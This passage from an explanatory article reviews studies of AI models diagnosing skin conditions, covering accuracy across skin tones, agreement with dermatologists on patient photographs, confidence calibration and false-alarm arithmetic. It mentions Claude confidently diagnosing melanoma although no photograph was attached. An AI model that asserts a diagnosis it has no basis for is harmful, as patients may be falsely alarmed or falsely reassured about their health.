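Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy. When Bhagwat and colleagues gave the opposite type for 97 of the cancers, GPT-5.2 dropped the right diagnosis from its list in ten cases and added it in two. This is weak evidence of harm because the researchers asked each question only once, and some answers would have changed even with the same skin type.

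The Dermflow study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between skin tones, but it had only 29 images in each group, and Dermflow received the same history for every skin tone. Dermatologists rated treatment plans lower for the darkest skin than for the lightest, even though both Dermflow and Claude had been given the correct diagnosis. Dermflow's plans scored 3.47 out of 5 for the darkest skin and 4.20 for the lightest, and Claude's scored 3.44 and 4.35. The gap came from plans for rashes, not tumours. The models may be worse at planning treatment for rashes on dark skin, or the reviewers may have judged those plans more strictly.

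### Patients' own photographs

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Bhagwat and colleagues, though this figure does not measure how many send pictures of their skin. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three cheaper models on photographs people took themselves. The photographs come from SCIN, a public collection that Google researchers assembled in 2023 by advertising to people searching the web.

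Dolphin and Knowles had no biopsies, so they compared each dermatologist's answers with those of two colleagues, and then compared the models' answers with those of the same two colleagues. The table covers 78 cases.

| | At least one diagnosis in common | Same first choice as the two colleagues combined |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 74.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
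| GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 17.1% |

Gemini matched the dermatologists on the strict measure, but the dermatologists agreed with each other only 28.6% of the time. The cases were harder than average, and the collection does not record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, so Dolphin and Knowles had to infer it. Agreement also does not show which diagnosis was right. Claude's scores are probably too low, because about a tenth of its diagnoses did not fit any of the collection's categories and were counted as wrong.

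Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details helped Claude and slightly hurt Gemini. There were only 78 cases, so chance could explain much of either change.

A patient could not have used the models' confidence to tell which cases were difficult. On a larger set of 318 cases, their average confidence in the first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and it was nearly the same for cases the dermatologists found easy and hard. A chatbot can sound sure even without a picture, as when Claude diagnosed melanoma although Vohra had not attached a photograph.

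False alarms would also be common. Suppose 1,000 people photograph a spot and 20 of them have skin cancer. With the sensitivity and specificity that Bhagwat and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's answers would mention cancer to 16 of the 20 and to about 756 of the other 980. Only one in 48 of these people would have cancer, and four people with cancer would get no warning. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the spots in that study had all looked suspicious enough for a biopsy.

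The harm to a patient also depends on what they do next. Someone with a false alarm may lose only an afternoon at the doctor's, while someone with a missed melanoma may wait months before showing it to anyone. Researchers could measure this by following people after they consult a chatbot and recording who sees a doctor, how soon, and what the doctor finds.
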